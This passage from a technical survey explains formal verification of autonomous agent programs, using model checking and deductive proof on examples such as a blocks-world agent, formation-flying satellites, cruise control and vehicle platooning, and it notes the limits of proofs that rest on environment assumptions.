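Exporting also makes it possible to calculate probabilities. Dennis and colleagues added a Java class that lets the environment model assign a probability to each random outcome, which AJPF then attaches to the corresponding transition. They exported the result to PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. In one example, a pilotless aircraft takes evasive action if it believes a collision is coming, but its sensor detects only 90% of such threats. PRISM calculated a 90% probability that the aircraft would evade a collision if one was possible. The property being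 checked uses P(collision) instead of B(collision) because it must also cover threats the sensor misses.

That answer was obvious from how they built the example, so checking it tests the translation more than the aircraft. The models were also tiny, with 16 to 408 states. AJPF took 1 to 19 seconds to generate them, and PRISM took 1.3 seconds for each.

The two-stage method has drawbacks too. A certifying authority may want evidence that both tools are reliable, and providing it can be expensive. AJPF also has to build the whole graph. If it checked a property such as ◇*p* directly, it could stop following a path as soon as *p* became true.

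### Slicing

Another way to save time is to shrink the program before checking it. Property-based slicing does this by removing parts that cannot affect whether a given property holds. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues introduced a slicing algorithm for AgentSpeak in *State-space reduction techniques in agent verification* (2004) and tried it on a program inspired by the routine tasks of Mars rovers.

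To check when the rescue robot believes it can leave, a slicer could remove the plan that sends a message to the lifting robot, because none of the plans above depend on that message. It would have to keep that plan to check whether the lifting robot is told about the human. Each property therefore needs its own slice, so slicing is hard to combine with exporting one full graph for many properties.

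Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher updated the slicing algorithm in *Slicing Agent Programs for More Efficient Verification* (2019). They note that the earlier version, from *Property-based slicing for agent verification* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2009), reduced the time needed to check one property by 61%. That would shorten a nine-hour check to three and a half hours. But slicing does not stop the number of states from growing exponentially, so a few more agents could cancel out the time saved.

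### vGOAL and a warehouse with three robots

Yang and Holvoet designed a checker for vGOAL, a language based on GOAL for specifying the decisions of autonomous systems. Their translator builds the state graph using the same decision procedure as a running vGOAL agent, then passes the graph to NuSMV, a widely used model checker, or to Storm, which handles probabilities. They also proved that the graph is equivalent to the behaviour prescribed by vGOAL's definition, which settles for vGOAL the question left open about AIL's GOAL interpreter. The proof covers the translation algorithm, not the code that implements it.

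They tested the checker on a real logistics system in which three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point. The robots must keep their batteries charged and, to avoid collisions, get permission before entering each location. The table shows how the computing resources needed for checking grew with the number of deliveries assigned to each robot.

| Deliveries per robot | States | Building the NuSMV model | Checking in NuSMV |
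|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,799 | 90 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 22,572 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 45,743 | 6 hours 57 minutes | 24 minutes |

With two deliveries each, the warehouse program has about as many states as the garbage-collecting program did in AJPF, and the whole check took under two hours, compared with nine in AJPF. But the programs differ, and Yang and Holvoet used a much newer computer, so this does not establish that their method is faster. They plan to compare the two methods directly. In both systems, running the agent's decision procedure to generate the states takes far longer than checking the finished graph, so a faster model checker would make little difference to the total time.

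To find errors sooner, Yang and Holvoet also split the largest problem into eleven smaller ones. Three of these follow a single robot through its deliveries, and the other eight cover every combination in which each of the three robots has just one delivery. Checking all eleven took 25 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for the full problem. Any error this method finds means the full program is faulty. But the method can miss errors that arise only when several robots work through a series of deliveries together, so a clean result does not prove that the full program is correct.

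## A block-stacking agent proved correct by deduction

A single deductive proof can cover every size of problem, whereas the checks of the rescue robot and the warehouse each covered only one. The agent language GOAL has a logic for such proofs, which work from the text of the program. The blocks world, a standard toy problem in which an agent restacks labelled blocks on a table, is simple enough that a proof can be shown almost in full.

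### Goals as states to reach

In many early agent languages, a "goal" was a plan, a list of things to do. Logicians who studied agents used the word for a state of affairs the agent wants to bring about, so their theorems did not apply to the programs people wrote. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues designed the language GOAL to close this gap and presented it in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*. A journal article on its logic, *A verification framework for agent programming with declarative goals*, followed in 2007.

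A GOAL agent's mental state is a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩, where Σ is the set of its beliefs and Γ the set of its goals. As before, B stands for belief and G for goals. Every mental state must meet four conditions:

- The beliefs are consistent.
- Each goal is possible on its own. Two goals may conflict, because the agent can achieve them at different times.
- The agent does not believe that it has already achieved any of its goals.
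- Anything that follows from a goal is also a goal, unless the agent already believes it or it is trivially true.

A program consists of a starting mental state and a set of conditional actions. Each conditional action has the form φ → do(*a*), meaning that the agent may do *a* when its mental state satisfies φ. The agent picks among them in no fixed order. If it picks one whose condition is false or whose action is impossible, nothing changes. The logic's only assumption about the order is that it is fair, meaning that however long the agent has run, every conditional action will be picked again.

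GOAL agents follow a strategy called blind commitment. They keep a goal until they believe they have achieved it, then drop it. A programmer can override this with an explicit "drop" action. For any other action *a*, the strategy gives a rule about how goals persist:

{Gφ} *a* {Bφ ∨ Gφ}

### From single actions to whole runs

The rule is written as a Hoare triple. {φ} *a* {ψ} means that if φ holds before the agent tries *a*, then ψ holds afterwards. Under this rule, an agent that had a goal before trying *a* will afterwards either believe it has achieved the goal or still have it. If *a* is impossible then, the agent's mental state stays the same, so ψ must already hold.

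The programmer supplies triples for how each action changes the agent's beliefs and for what it leaves unchanged, such as "moving *b* does not move *a*". The logic supplies the triples about goals. To prove {φ} ψ → do(*a*) {χ} for a conditional action, one shows that {φ ∧ ψ} *a* {χ} holds and that χ follows from φ when ψ is false.

De Boer and colleagues then proved that triples like these are enough to establish properties of whole runs.

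| Property | What to prove |
|---|---|
| □φ (φ is an invariant) | φ holds at the start, and {φ} *b* {φ} for every conditional action *b* |
| φ ensures ψ | {φ ∧ ¬ψ} *b* {φ ∨ ψ} for every *b*, and {φ ∧ ¬ψ} *b* {ψ} for at least one *b* |
| φ leads to ψ, written φ ↦ ψ | A chain of "ensures" steps from φ to ψ, covering every branch |

The "ensures" rule depends on fairness, which guarantees that every action eventually gets its turn. If no action can take the agent out of φ except into ψ, and at least one action would take it to ψ, then an agent in φ must eventually reach ψ. The proof doesn't require examining individual runs, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the program.

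### A proof for three blocks

*Programming Rational Agents in GOAL* (Hindriks, 2009) gives a blocks-world program with two rules. One puts a block on the tower where it belongs if that tower is already correct down to the table. The other moves a misplaced block to the table. A block is misplaced if it or any block below it is not where the goal requires.

Suppose that *c* is on *a*, while *a* and *b* are on the table. The goal is to have *a* on *b*, *b* on *c*, and *c* on the table. If [b,c] stands for "*b* is on *c* and *c* is on the table", and so on, the two rules give five conditional actions:

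```
1.  G[b,c]   ∧ B[c]     →  move b onto c
2.  G[a,b,c] ∧ B[b,c]   →  move a onto b
3.  G[c]                →  move c to the table
4.  G[b,c]              →  move b to the table
5.  G[a,b,c]            →  move a to the table
```

A move is possible only if nothing is on top of the block or its destination. The table always has room.

The proof needs the invariant that the agent's beliefs describe a legal arrangement, where every block is in exactly one place and has at most one block directly on top of it. The invariant holds at the start, and all five actions preserve it because each move takes a block with nothing on it to a free place and leaves the other blocks where they are.

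The quantity that decreases is the number of misplaced blocks.

| Where the agent believes the blocks are | Misplaced | The only action that changes anything |
|---|---|---|
| *c* on *a*; *a* and *b* on the table | 3 | 3 (*c* to the table) |
| All on the table | 2 | 1 (*b* onto *c*) |
| *b* on *c*; *a* and *c* on the table | 1 | 2 (*a* onto *b*) |
| *a* on *b*, *b* on *c*, *c* on the table | 0 | None |

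Each row ensures the next. In the first row, for example, action 1 does nothing because *c* is not yet on the table, and action 2 does nothing because *b* is not yet on *c*. Action 4 "moves" *b* to the table, where it already is. Action 5 is impossible because *c* is on top of *a*. Action 3 leads to the second row:

{B(*c* on *a*) ∧ G[a,b,c]} move *c* to the table {B(*c* on the table) ∧ G[a,b,c]}

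The part about belief comes from the programmer's description of the move. The part about the goal comes from the persistence rule, which means the agent now either believes [a,b,c] or still has it as a goal. Moving *c* left *a* on the table, so the agent cannot believe [a,b,c], and the goal remains.

Without fairness, the agent could choose action 4 forever. Chaining the three steps gives G[a,b,c] ↦ B[a,b,c] from this starting position. Once the agent believes the tower is complete, it drops the goal, and all five conditions become false.

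### Any number of blocks

Counting misplaced blocks does not always capture progress. If *a* starts on top of *c*, the agent must first put *a* on the table, where it is still misplaced, so the count stays the same. A slightly finer score solves this by assigning 2 to each misplaced block that is on another block, 1 to each misplaced block on the table, and 0 to each block in position.

Every move that changes anything lowers this score. The program moves only misplaced blocks, either into position or from another block to the table. Since the moved block has nothing on top of it, no other block's score changes.

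The agent also cannot get stuck while the score is above zero. Every block above a misplaced block is misplaced too, so the top block of any tower containing a misplaced block is misplaced and free to move. If it is not on the table, the agent can move it there. In the remaining case, every misplaced block stands alone on the table. The one that comes lowest in the target arrangement, *x*, must belong on some block *y* that is already in position. Nothing can be on *y*, because any block there would have to be in position, and the goal allows only *x* on *y*. The agent can therefore move *x* onto *y*.

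So each arrangement ensures one with a lower score, and the agent reaches its goal from any start. With *n* blocks, it makes at most 2*n* real moves. The proof does not show that the agent uses the fewest moves possible, and Hindriks notes that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard.

Three blocks can form 13 different arrangements and ten can form almost 59 million, but the argument is equally long for both. The original GOAL logic is propositional, so it has no variables for arbitrary blocks and needs separate formulas for each number of blocks. It therefore cannot express the argument as a single theorem, and extending the result to any number of blocks takes ordinary mathematical reasoning about those formulas.

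*A Verification Logic for GOAL Agents* (Hindriks, 2010) uses a first-order logic, which does have such variables, and gives a procedure for translating a program into axioms. The procedure works only for agents with a single goal at a time. Listing an agent's goals does not rule out further goals, and Hindriks found no satisfactory way to rule them out when there were several. The block-stacking agent fits this restriction because its whole target is one goal.

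### When the agent may switch plans

A GOAL agent completes each action before choosing another. In languages with multi-step plans, the agent may be able to switch plans halfway, which can affect whether a property holds. In *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, Alechina, Dastani and colleagues therefore include the execution strategy in the formula they prove. They use a version of propositional dynamic logic, in which [π]φ means that φ holds after every completed run of program π.

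SimpleAPL is a reduced version of the agent languages 3APL and 2APL. For an agent that finishes each plan before starting another, the formula has roughly the form [(π₁ ∪ π₂)*]φ, where ∪ means "choose one" and the star means "repeat any number of times". For an agent that may switch between unfinished plans, the choice is between single steps of those plans.

One example is a vacuum cleaner that works in two rooms. Its plan for room 2, which it adopts only when its battery is charged, is to move there if necessary and then suck. It has a similar plan for room 1. If the agent always completes one plan before starting the next, room 2 is clean whenever the plan for room 2 has finished. If it can switch partway through, it can drive to room 2, start the plan for room 1, drive back to room 1, and then resume the plan for room 2. The next step of that plan is to suck, so the agent cleans room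 1 instead and drains its battery.

Neither strategy is always better. An agent that cannot switch plans cannot respond to something urgent until it finishes its current one. Alechina and colleagues translate the program and property into a formula that the theorem prover MSPASS can check automatically. For simplicity, they assume that the agent's beliefs are always correct and its actions always succeed.

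### A gap in a proof by hand

Proofs by hand can contain mistakes. De Boer and colleagues illustrate their logic with an agent that buys two books online. They outline a proof in seven steps, discuss the first in some detail and leave the rest to the reader, but the last step is false for the program as printed.

At that point both books are in the cart, and the agent should pay. But another conditional action lets it go from the cart page to the shop's main page whenever it still has a book to buy. From the main page it cannot search, because it searches only for books not in the cart. It also cannot pay, because paying works only on the cart page, so it stays on the main page forever with both books unpaid. Fairness does not prevent this, since the agent can leave the cart page before it selects the action for paying. The error would disappear if the agent could leave the cart page only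 when a book it still has to buy is not yet in the cart.

A proof assistant guards against such gaps because a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every inference. In *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, Jensen formalised GOAL's logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and proved its rules sound. Jensen's persistence rule differs from the one in the earlier paper by de Boer and colleagues, which, for a goal φ, makes an exception only for the action "drop φ". That rule fails when φ is *p* ∧ *q*, because dropping *p* also removes the goal *p* ∧ *q*. Jensen's rule excludes every drop action.

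Jensen also had to show that the triples describing an agent's actions do not contradict one another. If they did, no real program could match them, and a proof based on them would be worthless.

The formalisation takes about 2,400 lines. A further 1,100 lines verify an agent that fetches one block from another room. This agent has five actions and only one sensible choice at any time. Jensen describes such proofs as tedious, because Isabelle's automation is not designed for them. The framework is also limited to single agents and propositional logic.

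### Proof and search compared

Hindriks reports that the blocks-world agent has also been verified by model checking, using the Maude system. Model checking covers a particular set of blocks, while the deductive proof above covers any number.

Model checking needs much less help from its user than deductive proof does. Yang and Holvoet's checker for vGOAL builds and searches the state graph without further guidance. For a proof, someone has to find the invariant and the decreasing quantity. The score for misplaced blocks is easy to check but harder to invent, and a larger program may need many such ideas. MSPASS removes this work for SimpleAPL, but only for propositional formulas, so a proof for two rooms does not extend to twenty rooms.

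Both methods require someone to state properties and describe the environment, but a user of Isabelle must also know how to construct formal proofs.

For the book-buying agent, a model checker could have returned the exact run that ends on the shop's main page, while someone trying to prove the last step would learn only that they could not prove one triple. In practice the methods work well together, because searching small cases can find errors before anyone attempts a general proof.

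### What AI does to the cost

The main objection to deduction has long been the amount of work it takes. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) cites CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Dafny is a programming language that automates much of this work, but programmers often still have to supply invariants and decreasing quantities. Its developers have built a tool that uses language models to suggest them.

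Language models suit this task because a wrong proof does little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker will reject an invalid proof, however convincing it looks, and the model can try again. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an experienced user found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

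Kleppmann argues that if proofs take much less work to write, people will be able to verify far more software. They will also have more reason to, because AI is writing code that humans would otherwise have to review. Agent programs should benefit too, since Jensen found the same kind of work tedious.

Cheaper proof does not supply the specification. The property proved for the block-stacking agent was G[a,b,c] ↦ B[a,b,c], that an agent with the goal of building the tower will come to believe it has built it. An agent with just one conditional action would also satisfy this:

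```
G[a,b,c]  →  insert the belief [a,b,c]
```

The agent never touches a block, but its proof takes one "ensures" step and any proof checker would accept it. To exclude this agent, a person must add the requirement that its beliefs about the blocks match where the blocks are. Proving that requirement takes assumptions about the camera and the gripper, which are not in the program. Provers for hybrid systems, such as KeYmaera, can reason about continuous motion together with discrete decisions, but they also need a person to decide what the machine should do and to describe the physical world correctly.

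## Satellites and vehicle platoons: verifying the decision layer alone

A satellite's position and fuel pressure change continuously, while the agent programs described so far move between discrete states. The traditional way to verify both kinds of behaviour together is to model the whole system as a hybrid automaton, which has discrete states, such as "accelerating" and "braking", each with its own equations for how quantities like speed change over time. A model checker calculates the range of values these quantities can reach in one state, then uses that range as the starting point for the next.

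Dennis and colleagues explain why hybrid automata work poorly for complicated decisions. The range of values in each state depends on the states before it, so a checker cannot examine the decisions without also working through the physics. The most common kind of hybrid automaton allows only linear inequalities as conditions, so a single logical inference may take a series of transitions. The tools also scale badly as the number of discrete states grows. People who verify hybrid automata therefore often leave out the reasoning and treat every choice as possible, which can raise false alarms about choices the real program would never make.

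Dennis and colleagues do the opposite. They leave out the physics and check the actual decision-making program.

### Turning measurements into beliefs

Their satellite software has four parts. The table shows what each does when a fuel line bursts.

| Part | Role | When a fuel line bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Physical engine | Reads sensors and runs the feedback controllers | Reports the fuel pressure in thruster *x* |
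| Abstraction engine | Translates between numbers and beliefs | Adds the belief `broken(x)` when the pressure falls below 1 |
| Reasoning engine | Makes the high-level choices, as a BDI agent | Asks for thruster *x* to change to its second fuel line |
| Continuous engine | Does calculations on request | Works out a route back if the leak has pushed the satellite off course |

The abstraction engine turns the request to change fuel lines into settings for several valves. It waits for the change to take effect, then removes the belief that the thruster is broken. If the next pressure reading is still too low, it adds the belief again.

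The reasoning engine receives four kinds of belief about its own satellite: whether the satellite is close to a given position, which thrusters are broken, which fuel line each thruster is using, and whether a route is available. Its only other inputs are messages from other satellites, so it never handles the pressure reading itself. Dennis and colleagues could list all these inputs by reading the code, so they knew what a model checker would have to vary.

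Michael Fisher, one of the method's developers, told Muehlhauser in the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* that the aim is to keep the agent as small as possible. He thinks its rules stay fairly readable as their number grows, but the proof methods scale less well. Planning algorithms therefore stay in the lower parts of the system, and the agent only chooses between the plans they produce. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes a similar division for robots in the nuclear industry, with machine learning restricted to narrow functions such as classifying images.

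### Guarantees about what the agent believes

Without the physics, a checker can no longer establish □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, which they read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The formula is slightly stronger than that reading, because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, whereas an agent with no belief either way would satisfy the English version. Similarly, ◇good becomes ◇B good, meaning that the agent eventually believes it has achieved something good.

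Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, defend this shift on two grounds. The first is practical: nobody can model the real world exactly, so nobody can be certain what effect an action will have. The second is a comparison with people, whom we regard as acting safely if they take the available information into account and competently make the safest decision they can. Safety arguments for aircraft usually rest on the assumption that a properly informed pilot will do this, which is rarely examined further, but it is possible to check whether an agent program does.

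The shift also separates two kinds of failure. An agent may choose an option it believes is dangerous, or it may choose a dangerous option because its beliefs are wrong. Fisher, Dennis and Webster consider it most important to rule out the first kind. Their rule is that if an agent believes achieving φ would eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. AJPF, the checker used for the rescue robot, cannot test that rule in general because it allows only simple facts as beliefs. The checks instead cover particular beliefs, such as whether a car believes it is a safe distance from the one in front. The guarantee therefore does not cover dangers that the programmer never represented as beliefs.

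Sometimes an agent has only bad options, and verification can cover only its choice between them. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) used AJPF to check a simulated taxi on a grid of streets. If the taxi cannot avoid a collision, it chooses to hit an obstacle that would cause little damage rather than one that would cause more.

A guarantee about beliefs does not rule out a crash. If a faulty radar always reports a clear road, a car that accelerates only when it believes the road is clear will drive into the vehicle ahead without violating its specification. The same gap between belief and reality allowed the block-stacking agent to insert the belief [a,b,c] without touching a block.

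Fisher, Dennis and Webster reply that verification must establish both that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. Engineers can use existing methods to analyse the sensors and control systems, then combine the results with those for the agent by ordinary logical deduction.

Dennis and colleagues did this for the rescue robot. AJPF had shown that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They added three assumptions:

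- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when one is in its square.
- It believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The human stays still.

From these, an automatic theorem prover derived that the robot eventually finds the human on the 3 × 3 grid. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the human could keep moving to squares the robot has just left.

This answers the objection only if someone also checks the rest of the system, and no real sensor is right all the time. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for probabilistic results instead, for example that if sensors and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, the agent avoids believing it is in a bad state 97% of the time. Similarly, regulators test a human pilot's eyesight as well as their judgement.

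### Satellites in formation

The satellites were a harder test than the rescue robot because nobody had written their code with verification in mind. They circle the Earth in low orbits about every 90 minutes, and each one is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. They therefore have to move into formation, and deal with a burst fuel line, largely on their own.

The developers first tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program introduced hardware failures at chosen moments. They also ran it on physical models in a laboratory and pushed them off course by hand. They model-checked the reasoning engine only after these tests.

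For the check, a small program replaced the other three parts and supplied random beliefs and messages. To limit the search, these inputs could change only when the agent took an action. This treats reasoning as instantaneous, so the check does not cover inputs that arrive while the agent is reasoning.

The table shows some of the results, from a laptop computer. The outcomes are all things that an agent comes to believe.

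| Outcome | Faults allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
| The satellite is holding its position | Thruster *x* | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The satellite is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | All three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Four satellites are in a line (leader's belief) | None | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| After forming a square, they are in a line (leader's belief) | None | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

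The last check took about nine times as long as the one for thruster *x*, despite having only slightly more states, because some states take much more logical inference to generate.

Every result depends on assumptions, which Dennis and colleagues write into the formula being checked. The simplest one has the form

PlanningSucceeds ∧ PlanExecutionSucceeds ⇒ ◇B maintaining(middle)

This means that if the agent always receives a route when it asks for one, and following a route always leads it to believe it has arrived, it will eventually believe it is holding the middle position. A reader can see the proof's assumptions without studying simulator code.

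The result for thruster *x* needs two more assumptions: that changing the fuel line always clears the fault, and that a broken thruster never makes the agent abort. The second assumption concerns the agent's behaviour as well as the environment, because the agent itself decides whether to abort. An agent that aborted at every fault would also satisfy the formula, because the assumption would be false whenever a fault occurred. Writing assumptions down lets a reader notice such problems but does not prevent them.

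Dennis and colleagues could not extend this result to faults in all three thrusters. Adding the assumptions for *y* and *z* made the automaton for the formula too large to build in a reasonable time.

The leader satellite and its followers were checked separately. The leader's results assume that any satellite told to take a position will eventually report that it is there. The follower check shows that a follower will send this report if its planning and flying succeed. Combining the two results, a method called compositional verification, supports a conclusion about the group without searching every combination of the satellites' states. The checks do not cover corrupted messages or an unknown satellite that joins the conversation.

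### The plans that testing had missed

Model checking exposed situations for which the tested program had no suitable plan. Dennis and colleagues added several plans, including these two, slightly simplified:

```
+broken(X) : { B aborted(thruster_failure) }
                 ← -fixed(X)

+broken(X) : { B repairable(X,Y), B fixed(X),
               ~B aborted(thruster_failure) }
                 ← -fixed(X), +!abort(thruster_failure)
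```

The first plan applies when the satellite has already aborted its manoeuvre and then learns that a thruster has just broken. The satellite removes any belief that the thruster has been fixed. The second applies when a repaired thruster breaks again, and the satellite aborts instead of attempting another repair. Both situations arise when information changes very quickly.

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* describes another error revealed by a failed proof attempt. If a satellite was ordered to move somewhere else while recovering from a burst fuel line, it could try to go to two places at once. The University of Liverpool (2015) directs readers to an archived virtual machine for reproducing the satellite results.

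### Cruise control and a proof about braking

Dennis and colleagues assumed that the satellites' sensors and controllers were accurate. For a car's cruise control, they could use an existing proof about the car's physical behaviour, which Loos, Platzer and Nistor had produced in 2011 with the hybrid-systems prover KeYmaera.

In the simplest case, one car follows another in a single lane. The leading car may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. The follower may always brake, may do anything while it is a safe distance behind, and may stay still once it has stopped. KeYmaera proved that two cars obeying these rules never collide.

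The safe distance comes from the worst case. Suppose the follower accelerates at the maximum rate $A$ for the whole of its reaction time $\varepsilon$, and then brakes at only the minimum rate $b$. Meanwhile the leader brakes at the maximum rate $B$. If the cars' positions are $x_f$ and $x_l$ and their speeds $v_f$ and $v_l$, the follower stops behind the leader when

$$x_f + v_f\varepsilon + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v_f + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b} \;<\; x_l + \frac{v_l^2}{2B}$$

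For example, if two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the reaction time is half a second, and $A$, $b$ and $B$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the follower needs a gap of about 79 metres.

Dennis and colleagues wrote a BDI agent that drives at the speed limit and lets the driver override it. Their simulator evaluates the safe-distance condition and passes the agent the belief `safe` if it holds. AJPF verified that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance behind:

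□(accelerate → B safe)

A second version of the agent changes lanes according to the UK Highway Code. AJPF verified that it moves left or right only if it believes that doing so is safe.

KeYmaera handles the equations of motion, and AJPF verifies that the agent's additional goals, such as overtaking, do not lead it to accelerate or change lanes when it believes this is unsafe. Neither tool verifies the program that evaluates the condition. If a programmer left out the term $v_f\varepsilon$, the car in the example would follow 15 metres too closely, and the agent would still satisfy the property that AJPF checks.

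There is also a gap between the two results. KeYmaera's rules require a moving car to brake when it is too close, but the property verified for the agent only forbids it to accelerate. A car that held its speed would satisfy the property and break the rules. The agent does have a plan to brake when it loses the belief `safe`, but it must also brake within the reaction time $\varepsilon$, and AJPF cannot measure time.

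### Joining a platoon

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, combined AJPF with a checker that does measure time. A platoon is a line of vehicles in which a professional driver controls the first one and the rest follow automatically, a few metres apart. A vehicle that wants to join in front of vehicle X follows this protocol:

1. It asks the leader for permission and names the position it wants.
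2. If the platoon has not reached its maximum length, the leader tells X to drop back.
3. Once X reports a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends its agreement.
4. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lanes by hand.
5. The vehicle switches on its automatic speed control and approaches the vehicle ahead.
6. When it is less than 20 metres away, it switches on automatic steering and informs the leader.
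7. The leader tells X to close the gap to about 5 metres, then confirms that the vehicle has joined.

A vehicle joining at the rear skips the steps involving X. To leave, a vehicle requests permission, drops back, returns control to its driver and changes lanes.

Each following vehicle has a BDI agent that carries out its part of the protocol. AJPF checked that the agent does things in the right order:

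- If it never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lanes or switches on automatic speed control.
- If it never believes that it has changed lanes, it never switches on automatic speed control.
- If it never believes that it is close enough to the vehicle ahead, it never switches on automatic steering.
- If it never believes that it has permission to leave, it never switches off automatic speed control.

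They also verified that the agent makes progress. If it asks to join, eventually receives agreement and is not already in the right lane, it eventually starts the lane change.

Despite the word "never", checking the property will also expose an agent that changes lanes just before the agreement arrives, provided the environment model includes runs in which the agreement never arrives. One of those runs will be identical up to the moment the agreement would have arrived, so it will contain the same early lane change and violate the property.

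The agent verification took about 12 hours. Checking several complete agents together in AJPF was out of the question.

### Timing the platoon in Uppaal

The researchers used the model checker Uppaal for questions about time and about the platoon as a whole. Uppaal works on timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks that all run at the same rate. A transition may require a clock to have reached a certain value, and it may reset a clock to zero. Clocks have infinitely many possible values, but Uppaal keeps the search finite by grouping values that allow the same future behaviour.

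Each vehicle in the model has one automaton for its physical behaviour and another for its agent. The agent's automaton leaves out the reasoning and keeps only the messages and commands that go in and out. Changing lanes takes 20 ± 5 seconds, and adjusting the gap and approaching the vehicle ahead each take 10 ± 5 seconds. A vehicle may fail to change lanes in time, but the model assumes it always completes the other two steps. The leader handles one request at a time.

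Uppaal verified each property in under 3 seconds for a leader and three other vehicles. A vehicle receives agreement to join only after the vehicle behind its chosen position has made room. Joining takes 50 to 90 seconds, and leaving takes 30 to 50.

### Putting the two halves together

Kamali and colleagues prove a theorem that combines the AJPF and Uppaal results. For two vehicles, the complete system is

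$$S = V_1 \parallel A_1 \parallel C \parallel A_2 \parallel V_2$$

Here each $A$ is an agent program, each $V$ is the vehicle it controls along with its surroundings, $C$ is the communication between the vehicles, and ∥ means "running alongside". The requirements are $\varphi_a$, which concerns the agents' beliefs, goals and actions, and $\varphi_t$, which concerns time.

The theorem has three premises:

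- $V_1' \parallel A_1 \parallel C' \models \varphi_a$. The first agent's real code satisfies the agent requirements when it runs with simplified versions of its vehicle and communications. These versions have no clocks, so "a message arrives within 3 seconds" becomes "a message eventually arrives".
- $V_2' \parallel A_2 \parallel C' \models \varphi_a$. The same is true of the second agent.
- $V_1 \parallel A_1' \parallel C \parallel A_2' \parallel V_2 \models \varphi_t$. The whole system satisfies the timing requirements when a simple automaton without beliefs or intentions replaces each agent.

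The conclusion is that the complete system satisfies both sets of requirements, $S \models \varphi_a \wedge \varphi_t$.

AJPF establishes the first two premises. They also hold for the real system because the versions without clocks are over-approximations, which allow a message to arrive after any delay, including one under 3 seconds. Each agent requirement must also concern only one agent, so that adding the other vehicle cannot affect it.

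Uppaal establishes the third premise for a model in which each agent is replaced by an automaton that sends and receives the same messages. The result carries over to the agents themselves because Kamali and colleagues treat an agent's reasoning as fast enough to count as instantaneous, so the replacement leaves all the timings unchanged.

Finally, a formula must split into parts that each involve belief or time, but not both. The requirement "the vehicle finishes within 5 seconds, and the agent believes it has started" is acceptable because each checker can handle one part, but neither checker can handle "within 5 seconds, the agent believes it has started" alone. This restriction excludes some requirements that matter for safety, such as the one in the cruise-control proof that the agent brake within a fixed time of learning that it was too close.

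The weakest part of the argument is the agent automaton, which has to behave like the agent program. Kamali and colleagues built the Uppaal model by hand. To check it, they wrote formulas describing the order of events in the automata and verified those formulas on the agent code. This checks the order of events but not their durations. The step times they give for joining add up to 30 to 70 seconds, but the verified range is 50 to 90, so the model must contain delays or durations that their description omits. They hoped to generate the automata automatically from the program in future.

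The agent program was also incomplete. Kamali and colleagues had planned two procedures for delayed communication between vehicles, one to keep the platoon safe through a temporary delay and one to dissolve it if the delay could not be overcome. AJPF could not verify any property with these procedures included, so they left both out of the verified program. The verified code also drives their simulated vehicles and was meant for a real one, but it lacks the procedures for delayed communication, one of the more dangerous failures a platoon can face.

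### Adding space

The 2016 study assumed that drivers change lanes safely. Kamali, Linker and Fisher removed part of that assumption in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) by adding a controller for lane changes.

The controller works with two kinds of space on the road. A vehicle's reservation is the stretch it needs to operate safely, including its own length and braking distance. A claim is a stretch it plans to move into, and works like a turn signal. To change lanes, a vehicle places a claim in the next lane and checks whether it overlaps any other vehicle's claim or reservation. If there is no overlap, the vehicle turns the claim into a reservation and occupies both lanes until it has moved across. If the overlap persists, the controller withdraws the claim and reports failure to the agent.

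Most of the earlier verification did not have to be repeated. The new controller exchanges the same messages with the agent in the same order as before, so the researchers did not run AJPF again. They reused the agent program with "only minor changes", though, and a strict regulator might want those changes checked too. For a leader and four vehicles, Uppaal confirmed that the new model cannot deadlock, that vehicles can still join and leave, and that the time limits still hold.

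That left the main spatial requirement, that no two reservations ever overlap. Linker had already proved this in Isabelle/HOL for a much more general kind of controller. Kamali, Linker and Fisher showed that their controller is a special case, because it never turns a claim into a reservation while there is an overlap.

The Isabelle proof rests on two assumptions about every vehicle on the road, including those outside the platoon. Each vehicle must keep its distance from the vehicles in front and behind, and no vehicle may move into a lane near the platoon while its claim overlaps another vehicle's space. The platoon's software can follow these rules but cannot make other drivers follow them.

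## Environment assumptions and the monitors that watch them

The platoon proof relies on drivers outside the platoon following certain rules. Every proof about an agent depends on assumptions about the agent's surroundings, because a checker needs an environment model to supply the agent's percepts. If something happens that the model does not allow, the proof no longer applies.

For example, when Dennis and colleagues proved that the rescue robot eventually finds the human, they assumed that its sensors and movement are correct and that the human stays still. If the human may move, the following run defeats the conclusion:

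1. The robot checks square (0,0) while the human is in (1,0). It correctly sees nobody, marks (0,0) as empty and goes to (0,1).
2. The human crawls from (1,0) to (0,0).
3. The robot checks the other eight squares. Each is empty when it gets there, so it concludes that the whole area is empty and that it can leave.

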